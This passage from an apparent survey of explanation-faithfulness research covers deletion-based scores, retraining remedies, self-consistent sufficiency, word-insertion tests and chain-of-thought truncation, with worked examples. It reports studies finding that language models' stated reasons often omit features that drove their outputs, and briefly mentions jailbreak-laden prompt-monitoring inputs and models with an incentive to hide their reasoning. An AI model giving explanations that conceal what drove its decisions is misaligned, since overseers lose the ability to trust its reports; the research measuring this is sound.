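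Huang and Chan found that rationale length was again affecting the scores. On film reviews, random importance scores kept about 80 words on average, while an established method called Integrated Gradients kept about 18. Random scores did better on sufficiency, by 0.132 to 0.089, and also beat every other established method in the comparison. Huang and Chan then rescaled each method's scores so that all methods kept the same expected share of words, and repeated the test at many shares. Random scores now came last on average sufficiency with both language models tested, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight methods with one of the models.

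Huang and Chan's results also cast doubt on using the empty input as the end of the scale. Carton and colleagues had reasoned that no rationale should be much more comprehensive than the whole text. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, Huang and Chan found normalised comprehensiveness above 1.5 for every method with one of the two models, which means that blanking out some of the words changed the output more than blanking out all of them.

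## Which altered inputs a fidelity score should compare

The normalised comprehensiveness above 1.5 that Huang and Chan found could have at least two causes. Blanking out some words may have left mostly evidence for the opposite answer, which would move the output further than an empty input does. Or the partly blanked text may have been so unlike ordinary writing that the output had little to do with the remaining evidence. The score would be the same in either case, and many researchers think the second possibility undermines every score that deletes words.

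### The objection from unfamiliar text

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it does not come from the same source as the model's training data. The objection runs as follows:

1. Deleting or blanking out words produces text unlike the training data.
2. Models behave erratically on such text, because nothing in their training shaped their response to it.
3. A fall in probability may therefore come from the strangeness of the text and not from the loss of evidence.

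A fragment such as "Spielberg wonderful" is clearly unlike a complete film review. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested whether models behave erratically on such fragments. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on entailment questions and on film-review sentences, repeating the training with ten random seeds. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from the test inputs and measured accuracy. They compared five ways of removing a word: deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder token, setting its internal representation to zero, stopping the network from attending to it, and averaging the predictions over substitute words proposed by another network.

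The removed words were the same each time, so any difference in accuracy must come from how they were removed. With BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the placeholder. With RoBERTa, cutting words out lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention to them. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though text with plausible substitutes should look the most natural. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar text, but here the cause may be that some plausible substitutes add evidence for the wrong class, as when "dreadful" replaces "wonderful".

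Unfamiliar text can also raise the scores without making any explanation better. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained sentiment classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested them on others. They expected fidelity to fall on the new collections, but it often rose. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the normalised comprehensiveness of an established method called DeepLift was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on short film-review snippets and 0.23 on full film reviews. Random rankings scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift was ahead by 0.04 every time, so the apparent improvement had nothing to do with DeepLift. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging a method by its lead over random rankings. (These reviews were unfamiliar before anyone deleted a word, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of deletion.)

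Hase and colleagues share the worry but reject the usual argument for it, whose most concrete form they credit to Hooker and colleagues. They argue that when a single trained model's probability falls, the cause is always clear, because replacing the words changed the output. Training on such text might have changed the response, but it would also have produced a different model.

Their own argument is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and measures a word's importance by replacing it with the placeholder. The placeholder never occurred in the labelled data, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. If the model gives "wonderful" a positive probability of 0.95 and the placeholder 0.90, the word's comprehensiveness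 is 0.05. With another random start, the placeholder might get 0.10, and the same word would score 0.85. Each score is correct for its own model, but readers would not expect it to depend so heavily on the random seed.

### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers use an explanation method to rank the features of every training and test example, remove the top-ranked share from each example, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed features held information that the new model could not get from the remaining ones. The drop is unlikely to come from the altered inputs being unfamiliar, because the new model trained on text with the same kind of gaps.

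But the retrained model may rely on other evidence. Suppose "Spielberg" and "wonderful" tend to occur in the same reviews. If someone deletes "Spielberg" everywhere and retrains the toy classifier, it will learn a larger weight for "wonderful", and its accuracy may barely fall. ROAR would then rate "Spielberg" as unimportant, although the original classifier relied on it for nearly all of its output. A retrained model can even learn to predict the label from the positions of the gaps, for example if a method removed the first word of negative reviews and the last word of positive ones.

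ROAR in effect returns to Yu and colleagues' comprehensiveness condition, which concerned how well a predictor could recover the label from the leftover words. It therefore tests reasonably well where the data hold information about the label, but is a poor test of faithfulness to a particular model. Hase and colleagues also point out that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it cannot score the explanation of a single prediction. A related method, EVAL-X, can score single explanations by training a separate evaluator on texts with gaps, but that evaluator may not rely on the same words as the model under study.

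### Training the model to accept gaps

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the prediction model itself to handle texts with missing words. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The method of removing words then made almost no difference.

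The fidelity scores changed too. The table gives the results for BERT on entailment questions, with sufficiency converted so that higher is better:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Anchors | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
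| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Random search | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Parallel local search | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same across many altered versions of the text. With ordinary training, it did better than LIME on sufficiency and far better than Integrated Gradients. After training with gaps, LIME did best, and all three were within 0.06 of one another. A researcher could therefore choose a different method depending on whether the model was trained with gaps.

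Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons across datasets and types of training. But random search optimises the same score that then grades it, so this result does not show that random words explain the model well. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced and which did best overall, has the same advantage. It starts from ten random sets and swaps words, accepting only changes that improve the score.

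Unfamiliar text probably helped these searches. Hase and colleagues reason that when fragments are strange to the model, it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32 once the model had trained on text with gaps. They conclude that higher explanation scores are not a reason to prefer an ordinarily trained model.

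Their remedy still changes the model. If a bank already uses a classifier trained in the ordinary way, retraining it with gaps produces a new classifier, and explanations of the new one apply only if the bank switches to it. Hase and colleagues also do not claim that this training removes the effect of the random seed. The training does give the model's output on a fragment a sensible meaning. With enough data, a model that has learned to label fragments should give each class a probability close to its share among the training texts the fragment could have come from. For the fragment "the", the probability of "positive" would be about one half if the data are balanced.

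Different ways of altering an input can produce similar patterns of results but different scores. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested features that language models had named as reasons for their own outputs, using eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on two tasks, advisor recommendation and prompt monitoring. In its control experiments, features that the models ranked higher in their explanations mattered more, and this pattern was much the same whether the researchers blanked a feature out or substituted a contrasting one. But stronger alterations gave higher scores for necessity, the tendency of the output to change when a feature changes. The size of a necessity score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the alteration.

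### Erasing part of each word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the model alone and make the damage to the text more gradual. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Zhao and Aletras set some of these numbers to zero at random, depending on the word's importance score. If $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $a_i$ is its importance on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered embedding is

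$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a list of ones and zeros, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists element by element, and $q_i$ is the chance that each number survives. For sufficiency, $q_i = a_i$, and for comprehensiveness, $q_i = 1 - a_i$. A word with an importance of 0.75 and an embedding of four numbers keeps three of them on average in the sufficiency test and one in the comprehensiveness test. The rest of the calculation follows Carton and colleagues' normalised scores.

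This "soft" erasure can distinguish between two methods that rank the same two words highest but in a different order. Ordinary deletion removes both words and gives the two methods identical scores. Soft erasure also removes the need to decide where the rationale ends.

To test whether the soft scores are better, Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a score ranks an explanation from an established method above a random one for the same input. They tested five methods on film-review snippets, news articles, abstracts of medical trials and reading-comprehension questions. Soft erasure raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

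These figures are low. Choosing at random would favour the established method half the time, and soft sufficiency did worse than that. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since only a strict win counts and the scores set negative differences to zero. The established methods may also not have been very faithful on these tasks, in which case a low diagnosticity would not indicate a flaw in the score. Soft erasure did not always improve the results, and on news articles it lowered the diagnosticity of sufficiency from 0.385 to 0.294.

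The comparison with random explanations may also be uneven, because random scores may keep more of the text, as they did in Huang and Chan's tests. Huang and Chan rescale scores by raising them to a power, chosen separately for each method and input. For example, two words with scores of 0.64 and 0.04 average 0.34. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, so the test then keeps half the words on average.

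Soft erasure only partly answers the objection. Zhao and Aletras note that it resembles dropout, a common training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, so the model may have been trained with similar damage. But if most words have low importance scores, the sufficiency test erases most of the text, leaving an input far from anything the model was trained on. Diagnosticity does not measure how unfamiliar the altered inputs are.

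### Sufficiency relative to a distribution

All of these remedies still compare the original text with a damaged one. Instead, one can compare it with other complete texts to which the same explanation applies. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define sufficiency in this way. Suppose a classifier decides that a photograph shows savannah and the explanation is "contains a zebra". The explanation is sufficient to the extent that other photographs containing a zebra also get the label "savannah":

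$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class, $e(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the other inputs $x'$. When the explanation is a highlighted word, the other inputs are texts that contain that word.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on sentences from film reviews, using a linear classifier whose weights they knew. Highlighting the word with the largest weight had an estimated sufficiency of 0.71, against 0.48 for always highlighting the first word. Highlighting every word should have a sufficiency of 1 by definition, but no other sentence contained exactly the same words, so the estimate defaulted to the lowest value, 0. This default keeps the explanation that highlights everything from getting the top score, as it did under ordinary deletion. But a very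 specific explanation can also score poorly just because matching inputs are rare.

The choice of $\mu$ can decide the result. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency from highlighted features to explanations of any kind, including written ones. It proves that an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another, unless the model's output is the same for every input that fits the explanation. Intuitively, if some fitting inputs lead to one output and some to another, a distribution can concentrate on the first group or mix the two.

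The Spielberg classifier shows this with known weights. It gave "Spielberg directs, and the ending is wonderful" a positive probability of 0.90, and the explanation is that the ending is wonderful. In two hypothetical collections of reviews, only the words "Spielberg" and "wonderful" have any weight. On a Spielberg fan site, 95% of the reviews that call an ending wonderful also name him. The classifier gives those 0.90 and the others 0.55, for an average of 0.88. In a general film magazine, only 5% of such reviews name him, and the average is 0.57. Using these averages to predict the output from the explanation gives an error of 0.02 on the fan site and 0.33 in the magazine, even though the classifier and the explanation are the same.

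If the explanation is "Spielberg directs", the choice of collection hardly matters. Every review that fits this explanation gets either 0.88 or 0.90, so the output is nearly constant and Nguyen and colleagues' theorem has little effect. Dasgupta and colleagues' formula would not show this difference between the two explanations. It uses only the predicted class, which is "positive" throughout, so both explanations would have a sufficiency of 1 in both collections.

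*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) contains a related theorem about the inputs on which a simplified explanation disagrees with the model. If these inputs are rare in the training data, the disagreement goes unnoticed until a modest shift towards them exposes it, even though the model has not changed. The paper recommends exploring a collection of explanations rather than trusting any single one. Researchers should at least state which distribution a sufficiency score refers to.

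### Letting the model write the alternatives

For a written explanation, it is hard to find other inputs that fit. One can search for reviews containing "wonderful", but not easily for medical records that match three sentences about a patient's risk. Nguyen and colleagues have the language model write the alternatives itself. Their score, SCSuff (for "self-consistent sufficiency"), takes five steps:

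1. Run the model on the original input and record the distribution of its outputs.
2. Ask the model for an explanation, which may be a chain of thought or a justification after the answer.
3. Give the model this explanation and ask it to write other inputs consistent with it.
4. Run the model on the new inputs with the original task instructions.
5. Compare the new distribution of outputs with the original one.

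If the distributions match, the explanation contained enough information to determine the output, at least for the inputs that the model itself identifies as fitting the explanation. Any difference means the explanation left the output partly undetermined, and SCSuff quantifies that difference with a measure from information theory.

SCSuff does not require researchers to guess what an explanation might omit, unlike tests with planted cues, which can detect only the influences someone thought to plant. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model is asked whether 3! equals 3 or 6 and is given a planted hint that the answer is 3. If the explanation omits the hint, inputs written from it will probably lack the hint too. The model will then tend to answer 6, so SCSuff should register the omission. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two kinds of test agreed where both were possible.

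They also found that the explanations were generally insufficient. SCSuff correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy and the entropy of the outputs. An earlier version of the abstract, under the title *Sufficiency is Relative*, called it uncorrelated with size and accuracy, so the relationship is slight but perhaps not zero. Larger and more accurate models therefore do not reliably give more complete explanations. The network's internal state at the final token predicted which explanations would score near the top or bottom. A developer might use this to flag poor explanations without generating alternatives.

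*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a much stronger effect of model size. Models tried to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. The two results are compatible because a model can succeed at editing by finding one change that matters, whereas a sufficient explanation has to cover everything that could alter the output among the inputs it describes.

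### The model's beliefs or real data

The case for using the model's own beliefs is that every explanation leaves things unsaid. When a doctor says a patient is at risk because of age, the doctor assumes the listener will imagine a roughly ordinary patient, not one with a rare genetic disorder. A test that included patients with the disorder would fault the doctor for omitting something nobody would normally mention. Likewise, it seems fair to judge a model's explanation against the inputs that the model takes it to describe. Nguyen and colleagues call this lenient standard a "favorable setting", and its leniency makes the poor results stronger evidence against the explanations.

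A good result is weaker evidence, because the alternatives the model writes may reflect its own bias. Suppose a hiring model prefers men and explains a favourable decision by the candidate's "strong leadership". If it associates leadership with men, most of the candidates it generates may be men, and it will approve them too. The explanation looks sufficient, though it conceals the preference. The fan site has the same effect in the Spielberg example, where a hidden cause goes unnoticed because it nearly always accompanies the stated one. An explanation that only states the verdict could also score well, because a model given "this review is positive" will write positive reviews.

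Low scores are ambiguous too, because the model may be bad at writing inputs that fit its explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models asked to change an input so that their prediction would change tended to make larger edits than necessary, and did not spontaneously try to predict their own behaviour. SCSuff does not require the model to find the smallest change, so this weakness may matter less there. Scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model writes its own test inputs. A model that writes a narrow range of inputs could score better than one that writes a wide range, even if their explanations are equally informative. This might conceivably hide some benefit of model size.

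Real data avoid these problems and are the better reference for anyone about to rely on the explanations. The data should come from the population the model will be used on. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations don't account for marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. They also split census records into two populations with different proportions of high earners, and measured how often people with the same explanation got the same prediction. Anchors scored highest in one population (0.934), and SHAP, which averages each feature's contribution over many combinations of the others, scored highest in the other (0.885).

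But the fan site is also real data, and it made a nearly irrelevant word look like a sufficient explanation. To find out whether a model's explanations will hold for its own patients, a hospital should test them on those patients' records. To find out whether the model relies on an unstated factor that usually accompanies the stated reason, the hospital needs records that contain one without the other, and it may have to write some of these itself.

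## Testing written explanations against changes in the predicted probabilities

Measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness requires a list of input words to keep or delete, which a written explanation doesn't supply. For example, if the explanation is "The review is positive because the reviewer calls the ending wonderful," a researcher could delete "ending" and "wonderful" from the review, but "reviewer" and "calls" do not occur in it. Other explanations rely on general knowledge. Given a text about a man in a black suit and the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", one model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation "Not all men are tall." Deleting "man" and "tall" from the input would not remove that reason.

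### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, avoided the problem by adding words to the input instead of removing them. Their counterfactual test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the input and record the predicted class.
2. Insert a word or a short phrase and run the model again.
3. If the predicted class has changed, read the new explanation.
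4. If the new explanation does not mention the inserted text, count it as unfaithful.

In one example, inserting "blue" to make the hypothesis "A tall person in a blue suit" changed the prediction from neutral to contradiction. The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which leaves out "blue".

The researchers know at least one thing that affected the prediction, because they inserted a word and the prediction changed. The word might have acted indirectly, by making the model rely on other parts of the text. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but think an explanation should mention the word anyway, since the prediction would not have changed without it.

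The insertions came from two methods. One tried random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and the other trained a second network to propose text that would lead to a different class. Both were tested on four versions of T5, a small language model by today's standards. On a set of common-sense questions, the two methods together changed one version's answer on 67% of the questions. In 88% of those cases, or 59% of all questions, the explanation left out the inserted text. The highest overall shares on two other datasets were 37% and 52%.

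These percentages depend partly on how many words and positions the researchers tried, because trying more would find more failures. They are therefore not estimates of how many explanations are unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues make the same point.

Their second test builds a new input from the explanation. One model had answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", so the stated reason did not lead to the same answer. This test resembles the later SCSuff, but it required explanations that follow fixed templates and could rebuild fewer than half of the sentence pairs.

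### Two flaws in the counterfactual test

Siegel and colleagues (2024) found two flaws in the test. One is that a model can pass perfectly by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the copy always contains the inserted word, even though it doesn't show which words mattered.

The other flaw is that the test only registers whether the top answer changes. An insertion that moves a class from 49% to 51% counts, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not. Siegel and colleagues measure the size of the change with the total variation distance between the probabilities before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

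$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

With two classes, one probability rises by as much as the other falls. The distance is therefore $\frac{1}{2}(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02$ for the first insertion and $\frac{1}{2}(0.48 + 0.48) = 0.48$ for the second. The counterfactual test counts only the first insertion, although the second has an effect 24 times as large.

### Correlating mentions with effects

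Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test, uses every insertion, including those that changed almost nothing. It asks whether explanations mention inserted words more often when the words had a larger effect. The score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the total variation distance and a variable that is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. With one variable limited to 0 and 1, the formula becomes:

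$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\overline{\text{TVD}}_{M} - \overline{\text{TVD}}_{\neg M}}{\text{SD}(\text{TVD})}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_M\, n_{\neg M}}{n^2}}$$

The numerator is the average distance for mentioned words minus the average for unmentioned words. $\text{SD}$ is the standard deviation over all insertions, and the $n$'s are the numbers of mentioned words, unmentioned words and all words.

Nine of the randomly selected examples that Siegel and colleagues print are enough to try it out:

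| Inserted word | Total variation distance | Top answer changed | Explanation mentions the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeout | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| joyous | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| gloriously | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| corrupt | 0.07 | No | No |
| prominent | 0.02 | No | No |
| shaky | 0.02 | No | No |
| badly | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| deliriously | 0.01 | No | No |
| wholesome | 0.00 | No | No |

The average distance is 0.46 for the four mentioned words and 0.02 for the other five. The standard deviation is 0.33 and the square-root term is 0.50, which gives a correlation of 0.67. The older test would use only "takeout" and "joyous" and would find no unfaithful explanations. If the model had copied its input every time, all nine words would count as mentioned and the correlation would be undefined, so copying can't raise the score. The correlation usually can't reach 1, because a word is either mentioned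 or not, while the effects vary by degree. Mentioning only "takeout" and "joyous" would have given 0.97.

For the full experiment, Siegel and colleagues picked four random positions in each input and tried 20 random adjectives or adverbs at each. Most of the results were odd, so they had a language model judge which ones made sense and kept the best 20%. Even so, the odd phrase "a takeout person" passed this filter. An explanation counted as mentioning a word if it contained that word or another with the same stem.

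They used three datasets with human-written explanations. E-SNLI has the entailment questions, ECQA has common-sense questions with five options, and ComVE has pairs of sentences of which one violates common sense. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, without any training to follow instructions. Each prompt included 20 solved examples with explanations by people, which the models imitated. These are the results for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

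| Dataset | Unfaithful on the counterfactual test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the counterfactual test and worst on the correlational one. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they usually contain the inserted word whether or not it had any effect. The e-SNLI explanations left out influential words slightly more often, but they also left out most of the words that had little effect, so a reader could learn something about a word's influence from seeing it mentioned. The correlational test's ranking is therefore more credible.

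Parcalabescu and Frank object to this family of tests in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They argue that the tests do not examine the model's internals, so they measure only whether its outputs are consistent with one another. Siegel and colleagues reply that if an inserted word shifts the output probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on that word, so it is fair to check whether the explanation reflects this. That seems right, although the test can show that a word mattered without showing how the model used it.

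### Model size and verbosity

The Llama 2 figures are now out of date, and the original team has since repeated the work on a much larger scale. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models from eight families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models imitating human explanations, and the other half were the same models after training to follow instructions. Each dataset had 20,000 insertions, which were checked more strictly for whether they made sense.

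They also tried a simpler score, the phi-CCT, which replaces the total variation distance with a yes or no for whether the top answer changed. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the full correlational score, while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 6%. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from fixing the first flaw, by counting the harmless insertions too, and little from measuring the size of the shift. This somewhat weakens the 2024 paper's emphasis on probabilities, which is reflected in its title, *The Probabilities Also Matter*.

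Larger models scored higher. Their explanations mentioned more of the words that had changed the answer and fewer of the words that had not, so the improvement did not come from writing more.

Instruction training seemed to make explanations more faithful on ECQA and less faithful on e-SNLI. Siegel and colleagues attribute much of this difference to length. The human explanations in ECQA are longer than those the instruction-trained models write on their own, while those in e-SNLI are shorter. Longer explanations mention more words, whether or not those words influenced the prediction. By asking instruction-trained models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", the researchers traced the full trade-off curve between mentioning influential words and mentioning words with little influence. Pretrained models of the same size often fell near the same curve.

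If a study compares two models' explanations without controlling for length, the wordier model could therefore seem more faithful, much as a long rationale can score well on comprehensiveness.

Siegel and colleagues add a caution about the effect of model size. If explanations that imitate human ones do as well as a model's own, perhaps people and models rely on the same words in these tasks. A capable model could then score well by writing what a person would find plausible, without access to how it reached its answer. They suggest testing models on tasks that can be solved in several ways, or where a model has an incentive to hide what it relied on.

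### What single insertions miss

Matching words is a crude way to check whether an explanation mentions the inserted word. If that word is "joyous", an explanation that describes the horses as happy counts as an omission, while one that states that "joyous" is irrelevant counts as a mention. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases. However, their T5 models had learned from short, formulaic examples, and current models vary their wording far more. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions, but early results suggested that this would introduce new errors. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses word matching, with insertions written by a GPT model.

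Inserting one word at a time can also miss words that matter. Suppose a review already calls the ending wonderful, and the model is nearly certain that the review is positive. Inserting "superb" will hardly change the probability, even if "superb" would have been enough by itself. An explanation that cites "superb" will then seem to name an irrelevant word. The test will also find no effect from two words that affect the answer only in combination, since it adds them separately. And because the insertions are all adjectives and adverbs, the tests don't measure the influence of names, numbers and everything else a model may rely on.

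Output probabilities can also be hard to obtain. Many commercial models do not expose them, and even with open models, extracting the probability of a class is awkward when the answer comes after a long explanation. The phi-CCT avoids this problem because it uses only the text of the answers. Another option is to run the model several times and count how often its answer changes.

### Are the factors a model names necessary or sufficient?

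*Necessary or Sufficient?* (September 2026) uses that approach with commercial models. It also avoids word matching by making each model choose its reasons from a fixed list.

In the first of two tasks, the model reads a made-up client profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals, and picks the most suitable of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it reads an ordinary chatbot request with three or four risky passages added, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice, and rates the risk from 1 to 5. Each task has 100 inputs. The model names the three features that most influenced its decision, in order of influence. The eight models are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

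Let $y$ be the original decision $M(x)$. For a feature $f$, let $x_{-f}$ be the input with only that feature changed, and $x_{+f}$ the input with that feature kept and the other changeable ones removed. Each score is a share of up to three trials:

$$\text{necessity}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[M(x_{-f}) \neq y\right] \qquad \text{sufficiency}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[M(x_{+f}) = y\right]$$

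If changing a client's age makes the model pick a different advisor in all three trials, age has a necessity of 1. If the model picks the original advisor in one of three trials when given only the age, age has a sufficiency of 0.33.

The order in which the models named their three features agreed only partly with these scores. The average rank correlation (1 for the same order, -1 for the reverse) was 0.35 for both scores on the advisor task. On the risk task it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.01 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.76 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, both on the risk task. The models cited jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests had the largest effect on the ratings.

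The models also left out features that mattered. On the advisor task, at least one unnamed feature had a higher necessity than the weakest named one in 57.6% of cases, and the figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. On the risk task the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

These percentages make the models' explanations look worse than they are. On the advisor task, they compare the best of 15 unnamed features with the worst of three named ones, and with only three trials per score, some of the 15 will score high by chance. It is fairer to compare the three named features with the three strongest unnamed ones. The average necessity was 0.584 for the named features and 0.561 for the unnamed ones. Because the unnamed three were picked for their high scores, even a narrow lead for the named three is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the models can identify what drives their decisions.

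More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to name. It left out a feature with higher sufficiency in 76% of advisor decisions without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning effort. The order of the named features did not improve as steadily.

Running the models three times is also a weak substitute for measuring probabilities. The models in the study always chose the most probable output, so the three trials will often be identical. A feature that moves the chosen advisor's probability from 99% to 51% could still have a necessity of 0, which is also the second flaw of the counterfactual test.

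### Cutting the reasoning short

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer allows a more direct test, because researchers can change the reasoning without changing the question. Later work followed the approach that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut off its reasoning after each sentence in turn, and asked it to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first of five sentences as it does after all five, it did not need the other four.

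The results varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the complete reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Larger models' answers tended to depend less on the reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the model with 175 billion.

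Lanham and colleagues recorded only whether the answer stayed the same. Later work follows the probability, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did for final answers. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the idea to three recent open models on hard mathematics, logic and science questions. After each sentence $i$ they force an answer, check whether it matches the final one, and record its probability $p_i$. The sentence with the largest rise is what they call the commitment boundary:

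$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The rise in the answer's probability is usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest single rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. From then on the probability stayed high, even though the later reasoning often included doubts about the answer and further checks of it.

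Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where the probability of the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. They therefore showed the abrupt rise only for cases in which the reasoning made a large difference.

### Altering the reasoning

Researchers also put errors into the reasoning to test whether the model uses the text that is there, since cutting text off shows only whether the model needs it. Lanham and colleagues give an example in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. They changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Sun scores such tests by how far the probability of the original answer falls, which is comprehensiveness applied to the reasoning instead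 of the input.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score every step separately. They alter the numbers in a step slightly and measure the change in the probability of the final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well:

$$\text{TTS} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|\Delta p_{\text{intact}}\big| + \big|\Delta p_{\text{altered}}\big|\Big)$$

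Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, $\frac{1}{2}(0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21$. The first drop is small because the earlier steps make this one largely redundant, so testing it only in its original context would have suggested that it hardly matters.

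On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did over 30% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps reduced it quickly. This is good evidence that the score identifies the steps that matter.

Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which seems to contradict Scalena and colleagues' finding that late sentences make little difference. The methods may explain this, since a model can do without a sentence and still be misled by a wrong version of it. Scalena and colleagues' own check also suggests this. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they altered numbers in the part up to the boundary and cut off the rest. But altering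 half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so they go too far in calling the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect.

How often an error in the written reasoning leads to a wrong answer depends heavily on how hard the model finds the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, cut off everything after that step and let the model continue. They read the answer from the continuation because asking for it in a separate turn, as Lanham and colleagues had done, gives the model a chance to work it out afresh. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between these sets, but the gap remained when Jia and Mu matched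 them. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers about 16 times as often in hard multi-step arithmetic (64.5%) as in school mathematics.

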